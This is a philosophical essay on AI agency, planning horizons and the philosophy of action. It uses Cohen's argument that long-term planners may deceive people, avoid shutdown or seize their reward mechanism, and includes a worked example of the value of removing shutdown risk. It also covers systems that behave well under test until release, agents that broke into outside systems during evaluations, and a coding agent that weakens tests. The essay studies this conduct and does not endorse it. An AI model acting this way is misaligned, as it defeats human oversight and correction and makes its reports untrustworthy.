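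There may be limits to what models can learn from reading. Chai and Railton say that models' reasoning about hypothetical cases is still shallow, and they leave open whether more data and larger models alone can produce reliable planning over long periods. A household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked has to look behind the milk, find the best-before dates and notice when its plan has gone wrong. Chai and Railton think this takes more complex reasoning than replying to prompts. If they are right, the most intelligent systems will tend to be agents, even though intelligence doesn't require agency by definition. Developers would then have a reason to build agents even if nobody wanted to delegate work to them.

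Agency without generality is much easier to find. Stockfish plays to win and changes its plan when the position changes, but only in chess. Chai and Railton call AlphaGo a specialist agent, and they see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is a modest sort of agent. The oracle is only an imagined case that people can dispute, while chess engines are real and clearly narrow.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

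In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his usage, full AGI combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

A system with generality and intelligence but little autonomy would resemble the oracle. It could advise on almost anything, but a person would have to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. A driverless taxi has autonomy and considerable competence but lacks generality. It has to make decisions too quickly to consult anyone, but it can only drive. A system with autonomy and generality but not much intelligence would take on any task without asking questions and fail at most of them.

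Aguirre thinks the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence makes people so effective, and would allow AI to replace them wholesale. In *Keep the Future Human* he proposes strict legal liability for harm done by systems that have all three properties, with exemptions to encourage developers to build more limited ones. He calls the alternative Tool AI, which could be extremely capable as long as it didn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

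The oracle is AGI by the Nature comment's account of what AGI requires, but not by Aguirre's definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term "AGI". Readers with Aguirre's definition in mind could take the comment to mean that machines can now do people's jobs without supervision, which it doesn't claim.

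Its authors still think autonomy matters. Johnson reports their view that increasing autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence but makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Danks told her that AI systems can now have dramatic effects on the world without a human in between. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also warned in Science in 2024 that increases in capability and autonomy could soon greatly amplify AI's impact. The risks they listed were large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control.

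Some of these risks don't depend on the system's agency. A criminal who gets instructions for an attack from a question-answering system supplies the goal and the actions himself. Harm can also happen without bad intentions. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) mentions a legal team that gave a court a document citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and a professor who insisted on failing students because ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. Osogami uses these examples to show that AI can affect the physical world through people, but they also show that it can do so without pursuing a goal.

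Loss of control is different because it involves a system that keeps working towards an outcome after people have tried to stop it. Some researchers trace this risk to long-term planning.

### Why a long planning horizon could be dangerous

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, call the systems that worry them long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen discussed the definition in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm whose purpose is to produce plans, and which ranks plans by how much it expects them to do for a given goal over a long time horizon. The argument that such a system could be dangerous goes roughly like this:

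1. The system compares plans by how far they would advance its goal, and it includes effects in the distant future.
2. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal. Over a long period, a plan that begins by acquiring them will often do more for the goal than a plan that doesn't.
3. If someone switches the system off or gives it a different job, it stops advancing its goal. Plans that make this less likely therefore tend to rank higher.
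4. People control most of the resources, and they are the ones who might switch the system off. Some of the highest-ranking plans may therefore involve deceiving them or taking control away from them.
5. If the system can find such a plan and carry it out, it probably will, because its designers built it to choose the plan that ranks highest.

The argument doesn't require the system to hate anyone or value power for its own sake. It also doesn't apply to every goal. Osogami mentions a proposal for agents that seek their own shutdown, and such agents would have no reason to avoid interruption.

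Cohen's main example is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. With Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, he worked out the conditions under which an advanced system of this kind would be dangerous. The system must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with the mechanism that delivers its reward would produce a high reward. Testing this must not have large drawbacks, and taking control of the mechanism must be possible. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that under those conditions the system would be likely to take over the mechanism and then put its effort into guarding it. More energy would always be of some use, because the chance of an interruption never falls quite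 to zero. People would be competing with the system for that energy, and Cohen thinks they would probably die out as a side effect.

The assumption about interfering with the reward is easy to doubt. Cohen finds it much less plausible for humans, many of whom wouldn't want to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they asked for. He says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. This leaves a gap in the argument, because training might give an AI system whatever makes people refuse the machine. Cohen answers that a system that considers different explanations of where reward comes from should also collect more of it in a complicated world, so developers who train for performance will tend to get such a system. That is a reasonable expectation for very advanced systems trained hard for reward, but it has much less bearing on weaker ones.

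### A resource that costs 10 and yields 1

The importance of the planning horizon is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a system can buy a resource for 10 units of whatever it is trying to increase, and that the resource yields 1 unit in every later step. If the system counts n steps, including the one in which it pays, the purchase is worth

−10 + (n − 1)

units. This is zero when n is 11. A system that counts 11 steps or fewer gains nothing by buying, while a system that counts 12 comes out one unit ahead, and a system that counts 100 comes out 89 ahead.

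Many planners have no end date and discount the future instead. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines expected utility in a way that covers both cases. A planner multiplies the reward it expects t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and adds up the results. If there is no end date, γ generally has to be less than 1, because a reward of 1 unit per step for ever would otherwise add up to infinity. The purchase is then worth

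−10 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −10 + γ/(1 − γ)

which is positive only if γ is greater than 10/11, or about 0.909. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later yields are worth 9 units and the system should decline. At 0.95 they are worth 19 units, and at 0.99 they are worth 99. Two systems with the same goal and the same understanding of the world can therefore differ over whether to acquire the resource, just because one of them gives more weight to the future.

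The risk of interruption has a similar effect. Suppose the system has a discount factor of 0.95 and there is a 5 per cent chance at every step that somebody switches it off for good. It then multiplies later yields by 0.95 twice for each step, once for the delay and once for the risk, so its effective discount factor is 0.9025. The later yields are worth only about 9.3 units, so the resource isn't worth acquiring. If the system could remove the risk, the yields would be worth 19 again, and it would gain by giving up anything up to 9 units to do so. A system that counted only five steps wouldn't give up anything, because the resource wouldn't be worth acquiring even without the risk.

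However, the threshold depends on how much a system must give up to get the resource. If it had to give up 2 units instead of 10, a system that counted four steps would already gain from getting the resource. More capable systems will probably find ways to get what they need while giving up less, so a planning horizon that is safe for one system may be too long for a more capable one.

A system could be very intelligent and still have a planning horizon short enough to make it safe. LawZero's short profile *Michael Cohen* notes that Cohen mostly researches designs that violate one of the assumptions behind his argument. One of them, Boxed Myopic AI, works in a sealed room with a person. It tries to maximise only the reward it gets in the current episode, which ends when the person presses a button to leave. The door opens only after the episode has ended. The system might understand well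 how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects come too late to change its reward, so it gains nothing by planning for them. Cohen admits that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some purposes, and his interviewer adds that businesses would normally prefer a system without it.

Cohen is also less worried about systems that imitate people. They might need enormous computing power to imitate people exactly, but they would act only about as effectively as the people they imitated. He called language models an "unholy hybrid" because developers first train them to imitate human text and then apply reinforcement learning. He thought the reinforcement learning was not yet very good. How reassuring this is depends on how much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning.

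### Whether to limit planning or unsupervised action

Cohen and colleagues think governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless and even "magnificent". He still wants to ban them for now, because nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't.

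They also think that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would try to get round human control without giving it a real chance to do so. A fake chance would work only if the system couldn't tell it was fake. A system that recognised the test would do best to behave well until its release. Cohen concludes that years of successful tests on weaker systems would be irrelevant to systems that can recognise a test. This is persuasive about tests that a system passes, since the system may be safe or may have recognised the test. Failed tests are still useful because they show that something is wrong.

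A ban also requires a way to identify dangerous systems. Osogami points out that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system. He thinks this is a poor guide to agents' abilities, because much of their reasoning depends on computation they do while running, such as searching through possible courses of action. It is also hard to set a limit on that computation, because several copies of an agent can work on the same problem in parallel, and one run can store its results for the next. If the agent learns while running, there is no clear line between training and use.

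Osogami would limit unsupervised action instead. Developers decide which actions are available to an agent, so they can leave out anything obviously dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is that harmless actions will combine into something harmful. He suggests that regulators should allow an agent to take T actions in a row only when there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk. If experience shows that 100 actions are safe, the agent may take 101, and after enough experience with 101 it may take 102. An agent that hasn't finished when it reaches the limit has to stop or consult a person. If several agents pass work to one another, their actions count together.

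Counting actions is much easier than working out what an agent is planning or what state the world is in. For the overnight coding agent, whose loop runs several hundred times, a limit of 100 would require somebody to get up a few times in the night to let it continue. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy.

But the number of actions doesn't measure foresight. The clerk copying letters performs thousands of actions with hardly any planning, and a single email could start a plan that takes years. Osogami accepts that length doesn't directly measure risk. He claims only that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including more dangerous ones.

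A bigger problem for the rule is one of his own examples, in which he warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a certain date, by which time its developers would have released it. All the evidence from before that date would look good, so regulators would keep raising the limit, even though 100 safe actions wouldn't show that 101 are safe. The limit would still restrict how much the agent could do before someone checked its work, and that may be a good enough reason to have one.

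### Narrow planners, added loops and long tasks

Planning far ahead isn't dangerous in every system. A chess engine that gives up a pawn for a better position ten moves later is making the same kind of investment as the system that buys the resource. More computing power would help the engine win, but no sequence of chess moves leads to more computing power, so its search never includes a plan to get more. The same is true of a program that controls a dam, if all it can do is open and close the gates. Planning becomes a threat only when a system represents people, money and computers and can affect them, which takes a good deal of generality. Aguirre therefore seems right to locate the danger in a combination of properties, and a rule based only on planning horizon would cover many harmless programs.

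Researchers have proposed advanced systems without agency, which might be enough to avoid the danger if it requires both general intelligence and agency. One of Holtman's designs is an oracle, an example of AGI that is not an agent. In 2025, Cohen's co-author Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without having goals of its own.

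People can turn an oracle, a system that only answers questions, into an agent by adding a scaffold. The chatbot and the overnight coding agent use the same language model. The model can also have a smaller role, as in the systems Osogami describes, where a separate program makes the overall plan and the model only solves the subtasks. The safety of an oracle therefore depends on the arrangements that stop people from putting it in a loop.

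The danger of the resulting system depends partly on which question the scaffold sends to the oracle. If the question is what a sensible engineer would do next, accurate answers will include an engineer's usual caution, and the system will stop where the engineer would have stopped. Suppose the question is instead which action would most increase a company's profits over the next 20 years. If the answers are accurate, the oracle and the scaffold together rank plans by their distant effects, which makes them a long-term planning agent by Cohen's definition, even though the oracle has no goal.

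The visitor who consults the oracle every morning could ask the same question and follow the same plan, but she can also refuse. Chai and Railton discuss smart glasses that watch what the wearer is doing and tell her the next step, so the system affects the world only through her. A person in either position is a safeguard as long as she understands the instructions well enough to object to a bad one. After years of good advice, she might have little inclination to check.

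Working for a long time also doesn't show that a system plans far ahead. The overnight coding agent might spend most of its 24 hours reacting to the latest error message. In July 2026 OpenAI published a post about long-horizon models, and that summer both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. An agent can do that kind of damage without planning past the end of its task, in which case it has no use for the access afterwards. An agent that went to some trouble to keep access its task no longer required would be better evidence of a long planning horizon.

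## What does the philosophy of action require of an agent?

The most influential tradition in the philosophy of action defines an agent as something that can act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires or intentions. People apply a similar test when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computer system and they ask whether it did so on purpose. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. If somebody tickles a sleeping woman, her arm may go up, but she hasn't raised it. The same kind of question applies to the overnight coding agent, because the code changes a great deal during the night and it isn't obvious that anyone is changing it.

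### One event, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established the standard conception of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it holds that intentional action is more basic than action in general, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. On Anscombe and Davidson's version, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light and alert a burglar. What you did was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still your action, because it is the same event as turning on the light.

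Suppose the coding agent removes a data table that looks like a duplicate but holds the only copy of last year's invoices. If the agent acts intentionally at all, it does so under the description "removing the table", not "destroying the invoices". Destroying the invoices would still be something it did, because an action only has to be intentional under at least one description.

Anscombe identifies the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking "Why?" In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to operate a pump, operates the pump to pump water, and pumps the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people in the house. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally. If he replied that he wasn't aware he was pumping water, he wouldn't be pumping it intentionally. She thinks people know what they are doing without having to observe it, and that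 this knowledge is the standard for the action, so if a man means to write one word and writes another, the mistake is in what he wrote.

The coding agent's log contains something similar. Before a command, the model might output "I will now copy the customer table". The command is wrong if it copies the orders table instead, whereas the model's summary the next morning is wrong if it lists a table that nobody copied. However, a language model will give a fluent answer to "Why?" whether or not it had a reason. People can do this too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on.

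### Causes that work in the right way

Davidson tried to explain what makes a reason the one a person acted on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the difference must be causal, meaning that Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that he could get one there together caused him to go.

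The standard theory of action says that a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson began with beliefs and desires alone. Most later versions add intentions, because a person can want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them without intending to see one.

It is unusually easy to check which reason caused the coding agent's action. Suppose it reruns the tests when its record contains two reasons to do so, a setting it just changed and the engineer's request for a test run every hour. An investigator could delete one entry, send the edited record to the same model a hundred times, and count how often the model still proposes running the tests. This experiment, which nobody can run on Larry, would show only which text caused the command. The standard theory also requires the cause to be a belief, a desire or an intention.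 Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have such states, which rules out dogs and leaves the question open for language models.

Davidson also saw that the right mental states can cause the right movement without the person acting. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement that they would justify, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

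The coding agent could have an accident of the same kind. Suppose its notes include the item "shut down the old database", and it writes so much about how to do this safely that the notes fill the disk and the old database crashes. The item helped to cause the shutdown it described, but the agent didn't shut the database down.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such cases. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, the frightened climber would have loosened his hands in the same way, whereas a climber who meant to let go would have pulled them free. Harry Frankfurt thinks the agent must guide the movement while it is under way, so it is a mistake to look only at what happens beforehand. None of these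 proposals has won general agreement, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way".

The coding agent does well on sensitivity and guidance. If copying a table fails because the dates are in the wrong format, its next command converts them. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature as it runs. Guidance distinguishes an action from a mishap only if we already have reason to think that a desire or intention is guiding the behavior.

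In another kind of deviance, the agent does act but gets the intended result by luck. Davidson imagines a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. A common response is that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned. The coding agent might spend an hour on a failing test, then update some software for an unrelated reason and find that the test now passes. A benchmark that only checks whether the tests pass would count this as a full success. To find out whether the agent repaired the fault intentionally, someone would have to compare the log with the plan.

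### Whether the agent disappears

Some philosophers think the causal account of action can't be repaired because it leaves out the agent. On that account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement, but nobody does anything. The objection is intuitive in the case of the coding agent. The model's output causes the scaffold to run a command, the command causes an error message, and the message becomes part of the model's next input. We could describe the whole night this way without mentioning an agent.

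One response is to look for a mental state that represents the agent's own standpoint. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care about which desires move them. A drug addict may want the drug but also have a higher-order desire, a desire about a desire, not to be moved by that want. Frankfurt says a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her. David Velleman replies that a person can disown almost any of her attitudes, so there must be one she can't disown if she is to take part in her own actions. He thinks this attitude is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and that it plays the role of the agent.

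Mele finds this misguided. Agents deliberate and decide, and a desire can do neither. On his view, the human agent is simply a human being who acts, and someone driven by a craving she rejects still takes part in what she does, although in a defective way. The standard theory was meant to explain only intentional action, so it doesn't have to explain self-control or wholeheartedness.

Christine Korsgaard makes the unity of the self more central. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a person has to make herself into a single agent by acting on principles instead of on whichever impulse is strongest. She also holds that we can understand agency only from the point of view of someone deciding what to do, whereas Velleman looks for the agent within a causal explanation. Critics of her approach object that it doesn't explain how anyone controls anything in a world where every movement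 has a cause.

These standards are demanding for the coding agent. The engineer might forbid it to weaken a test to make the test pass. This rule concerns which options the agent should resist, so it looks a little like a higher-order desire, but it belongs to the engineer. If the agent weakens a test on one pass through the loop and restores it on the next, nothing has settled which action it endorses. Korsgaard could reasonably see this as a failure to be one agent at all. This standard may be too strict for agency in general, since a cat can stalk a bird without endorsing its own motives.

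### Intentions as plans

Davidson's typical example of an action, flicking a switch, takes a moment, while the coding agent's job lasts all night. Michael Bratman has done more than any other philosopher to explain action on that longer scale. In his planning theory, developed from 1987 onwards, an intention is a commitment that organises later thought and action, and is more than a strong desire or a judgement that something would be good.

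Suppose you have one holiday a year and think Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie would be equally good. You can't choose by judging which is better, so at some point you just decide on Daytona Beach, and that settles the matter. Your plan is still partial, since you haven't chosen a hotel or a date. But because you intend to go, you now have to work out how, and each answer raises smaller questions. The intention also rules out conflicting plans, so you can't accept an invitation to spend the holiday in Poughkeepsie unless you give up the first plan.

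Planning doesn't work if you keep changing your mind. There would be no point in booking a hotel at the beach if you expected to decide again tomorrow where to go. So intentions have to resist reconsideration, though you should still reconsider if, say, a hurricane closes the beach.

Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have limited time and attention for deliberation. A being that could work out the best course afresh at every moment would need them much less. A chess engine is closer to such a being. It may look many moves ahead, but after its opponent replies, it searches again from the new position without any commitment to the line it preferred a move earlier. It therefore has a long planning horizon but little or nothing that Bratman would call an intention.

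It is harder to explain why someone should keep to a plan after her preferences change. A woman decides on Monday to write all Saturday, but by Saturday she would rather go to the beach. Bratman first suggested, roughly, that she shouldn't drop the plan if she would regret it by the end. He later appealed to self-governance, arguing that people generally want to direct their own lives and that this requires a point of view that is coherent over time as well as at any one moment.

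Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that we need a special state of intention to explain any of this. Every action takes time, and even making an omelette involves buying the milk before breaking the eggs. He thinks the ordinary requirement to take the means to your end covers the early steps and the late ones. If he is right, it is enough to ask whether the night's commands are steps towards a single end, and we don't have to find an intention inside the coding agent.

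### Whether a task list is an intention

If we apply Bratman's theory to the coding agent, its notes file is the obvious place to look for its intentions. Suppose that by ten in the morning the file lists four items: list the tables, write a script to copy them, convert the billing code, and run all the tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes such systems, which store their goals in ordinary language that people can read.

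The list persists, because the scaffold keeps the file and sends it back to the model. It is partial, and it prompts reasoning about means. For example, the item "convert the billing code" leads the model to search for every file that mentions billing. The list can also rule out options. If the agent has decided to keep the old table names, a command that renames one conflicts with the plan, and a competent model will often avoid it.

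Resistance to reconsideration is less certain. On every pass, the model reads the file and produces a new output, which could abandon the plan. Suppose two approaches are equally good and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of switching between them on each pass. Over 300 passes, the chance of never switching is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and the agent will switch three times on average. If each switch wastes several hours of work, it may never finish. With a 0.1 per cent chance of switching, it has about a 74 per cent chance of keeping to one approach throughout. An agent on a long job therefore needs the kind of stability Bratman describes, whether or not it has intentions.

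Plans can also be too stable. The coding agent drops its first approach around midday. If it did so because repeated failures showed that the approach couldn't work, it behaved as Bratman thinks a sensible planner does, but the change looks more like drift if the model just happened to propose something else.

An engineer could test how much the list matters by editing it. If she changes "convert the billing code" to "convert the payroll code" and the agent moves on to payroll, the list was directing the work. If the agent carries on with billing, the list only reported a plan that the rest of the record was sustaining. But even the first result counts somewhat against calling the list an intention. A person who finds a stranger's handwriting on her to-do list will normally ask who put it there, while the agent may treat the new item exactly as it treats its own.

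A person's list is also only a reminder, since she can lose it and still intend to go to the bank. The coding agent's only memory of this job is its notes and the record of the run, because the model's parameters don't change overnight. If anything in the system serves as a lasting intention to finish the billing code, it must be this text together with the model's tendency to act on it. That combination does most of what an intention does in Bratman's theory. Whether it is enough to count as an intention depends on whether the model has mental states or only produces text like that of someone who does.

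### The case for beliefs and desires in language models

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, meaning language models in a scaffold with memory and goals, plausibly have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with 25 characters, each a language agent. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Over the following days she invited other characters, collected suggestions and organised the event. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little would unite her conversations or explain why a party took shape.

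Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the leading theories of mind. Dispositionalists think that having beliefs and desires means being disposed to act as someone with those beliefs and desires would. Interpretationists, including Davidson, think that it means behaving in a way that is rational given those beliefs and desires. Representationalists look for internal states that stand for things in the world and cause behaviour in the right patterns. The sentences in a language agent's memory seem to fit this, because they describe the world and affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents do well on all of these views, so a sceptic has to add and defend a further requirement.

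A marionette could also behave like someone with desires. To exclude it, they propose that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about each of its movements explain those movements. This test excludes the marionette because the puppeteer has such beliefs and desires. It doesn't exclude a coding agent that runs while its engineer is asleep, because the engineer has no beliefs or desires about the agent's next command.

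Evidence also comes from inside the models. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model had built something like a picture of the board.

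Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They are much less sure that the models have desires and intentions, because these also require stable dispositions to act. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not conclusive. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports coherent preferences in every model tested, such as a preference for saving more lives. But the models were choosing between described outcomes, which is much less than working towards one.

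Stability matters especially to interpretationists. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can usefully credit a system with beliefs if knowing them helps us predict what it will do next. He recommends Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* as a guide to this approach. He and his student Khurram Yamin found that, in simple decision problems, strong models behave almost as though a single set of beliefs guided their choices.

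However, the same model can take on very different personas under different prompts. Wilder asks whether the beliefs would then belong to the model, to the model with its instructions, or to the model with a whole conversation. This complicates Mele's answer to the disappearing agent. He can easily say that the human agent is just the human being, because we already know where one human being ends and another begins. If the same model runs two coding agents on the same night, one keeping the old table names and the other replacing them, the model as a whole can't sensibly intend both, so each intention would have to belong to a separate run.

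### The case against

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, the coding agent's list has no literal meaning, even though the engineer can read it and the scaffold can run the commands it leads to. That would make the list a poor candidate for a plan. But accepting the argument also means giving up the natural view that the agent's notes mean what they appear to mean, so we have reason to want strong support for its claim about intentions.

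Maud van Lier objects to how freely AI researchers use the word "agent". In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, she proposes reserving it for systems that can have things be "up to" them, and she questions whether language models qualify. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a more detailed threshold in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. An agent's history, adaptable range of abilities and environment must always influence its goals and actions, which must influence them in turn. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations has very little history. The coding agent comes closer, since its notes shape what it does and it adds to them as it works. It can also extend its abilities by writing a script to use later. But the engineer set its main goal, and nothing it learns is likely to change that goal.

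Patrick Butlin has developed what may be the best argument that current AI systems lack desires, though he accepts that many of them are agents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes two ways of training. In supervised learning, a system learns to match correct examples, as when an image classifier learns to label cats. Only reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, makes a system sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning their usefulness for getting something else. Butlin thinks this sensitivity makes the system an agent. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. AlphaZero seems to qualify, since it searches through possible moves.

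Butlin's argument about desires appears in a 2024 paper. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne University, compares that paper with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. Butlin borrows an example from Warren Quinn, in which Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, but it seems wrong to say he has any reason to turn on radios. If he has none, storing a goal and acting on it isn't enough for desire.

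Butlin suggests two further conditions. The first is that the system must choose actions by a process whose job is to find what will achieve its objectives. A language model is originally trained only to predict text, so when it proposes copying a table, it may just be continuing the log as an engineer's log would usually continue. One way to check would be to look at cases where engineers usually make a mistake, which a model pursuing the goal would tend to avoid and a model only imitating engineers would tend to repeat. Training that rewards finished work should make the model more likely to pursue the goal.

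The second condition is that desires must come from processes that tend to make them fit together. People's desires change when they conflict or lead to frustration, and people sometimes reflect on a desire and reject it. The characters in Smallville reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals, and the coding agent is in much the same position. A new employee may also spend the night on a job that someone else chose, but she does it because she wants to be paid, to learn, or to impress her manager. The coding agent's goal has no such connection to anything else it wants.

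It isn't clear that every desire needs a history of this kind. A craving that appears suddenly after a head injury and conflicts with everything else a person wants would still seem to be a desire. Butlin's conditions may describe what human desires are usually like, rather than what any desire must be like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could also say that the coding agent's goal is better integrated than Radioman's urge, since it organises hundreds of smaller goals. But the smaller goals all serve the one the engineer supplied, and the agent never has occasion to consider the value of that goal.

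If Butlin is right about both agency and desire, the coding agent may be an agent that has no desires. Davidson's original version of the standard theory rules out such an agent, because on that version every action begins with a desire.

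## Can something be an agent without beliefs and intentions?

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can swim towards sugar. It has no brain, and it would be strange to say that it believes the sugar is nearby or intends to reach it. Yet swimming is something it does, unlike drifting in a current, which just happens to it. To include cases like this, some philosophers define agency without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Others keep these words but make them much easier to apply, or treat agency as a matter of degree. The overnight coding agent does well on most of these accounts but worst on minimal agency, even though a bacterium satisfies it.

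### Minimal agency

In *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper on cognitive science and AI, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that most definitions of agency rely on words like "action" and "goal", which need explaining just as much. They found that the definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derived three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

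Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, we would have to ask what made the observer a single thing, and appealing to a second observer would raise the same question. So the system has to create its own boundary, as a cell does by making its membrane.

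Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. One might think this is about who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind supplies most of the energy. One might instead look at whose changes best predict what happens next. But a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way, and for most of the descent gravity and the air determine what happens to both. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the asymmetry like this:

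dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, during an interval T

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, so the first line is symmetric between them. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as whether the diver is standing on rock or is in the air. In the second line, the system's own state changes some of those conditions during a certain period. The diver does this when she pushes off with her legs and goes from standing to falling, although gravity causes nearly all of the motion that follows.

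Normativity means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't directed at anything, so it isn't an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues describe a kind of system that could meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes that keep one another going. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and any of them would run down if cut off from the network. The system is an agent if it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

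A bacterium fits this description well. Its metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane holds the chemicals of the metabolism together, and both need sugar. The bacterium tends to reach places with more sugar by changing how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, reverse their rotation. It doesn't need any idea of where it is, because it senses only how the sugar concentration changes over time. More sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anybody thinks so, because these processes would stop without it.

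The first four rows of the table give the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues. The last two apply their conditions to the thermostat and the coding agent.

| System | Draws its own boundary? | Source of the activity? | Activity serves its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
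| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Partly | No |
| Overnight coding agent | No | Partly | No |

The thermostat switches the heater on and off, but somebody else chose the set point, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. People also decide whether the heater counts as part of it. A thermostat in an otherwise unheated hut, with circuits that would crack in a frost, would be a little closer to agency because it would preserve itself by heating the hut. But its parts still wouldn't maintain one another, and they could be stored separately for years and still work when reassembled.

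Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the three conditions to ChatGPT and to agents built on similar models. They found it hard to say what would count as the individual. It could be the text going through the model, the model that transforms the text, or the hardware, which could also run other programs. None of these exists because of its own activity. The norms also come from outside, since developers choose the training objective and the model would not fall apart if it performed badly.

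They also argue that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to check. This argument is weak against the coding agent, which detects its mistakes through failed tests and often corrects them, although the tests still reflect what the engineer wants.

Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous on interactional asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to its prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. The coding agent's notes file serves the same purpose. The scaffold feeds the model's output back to it, so the model partly determines what it reacts to next.

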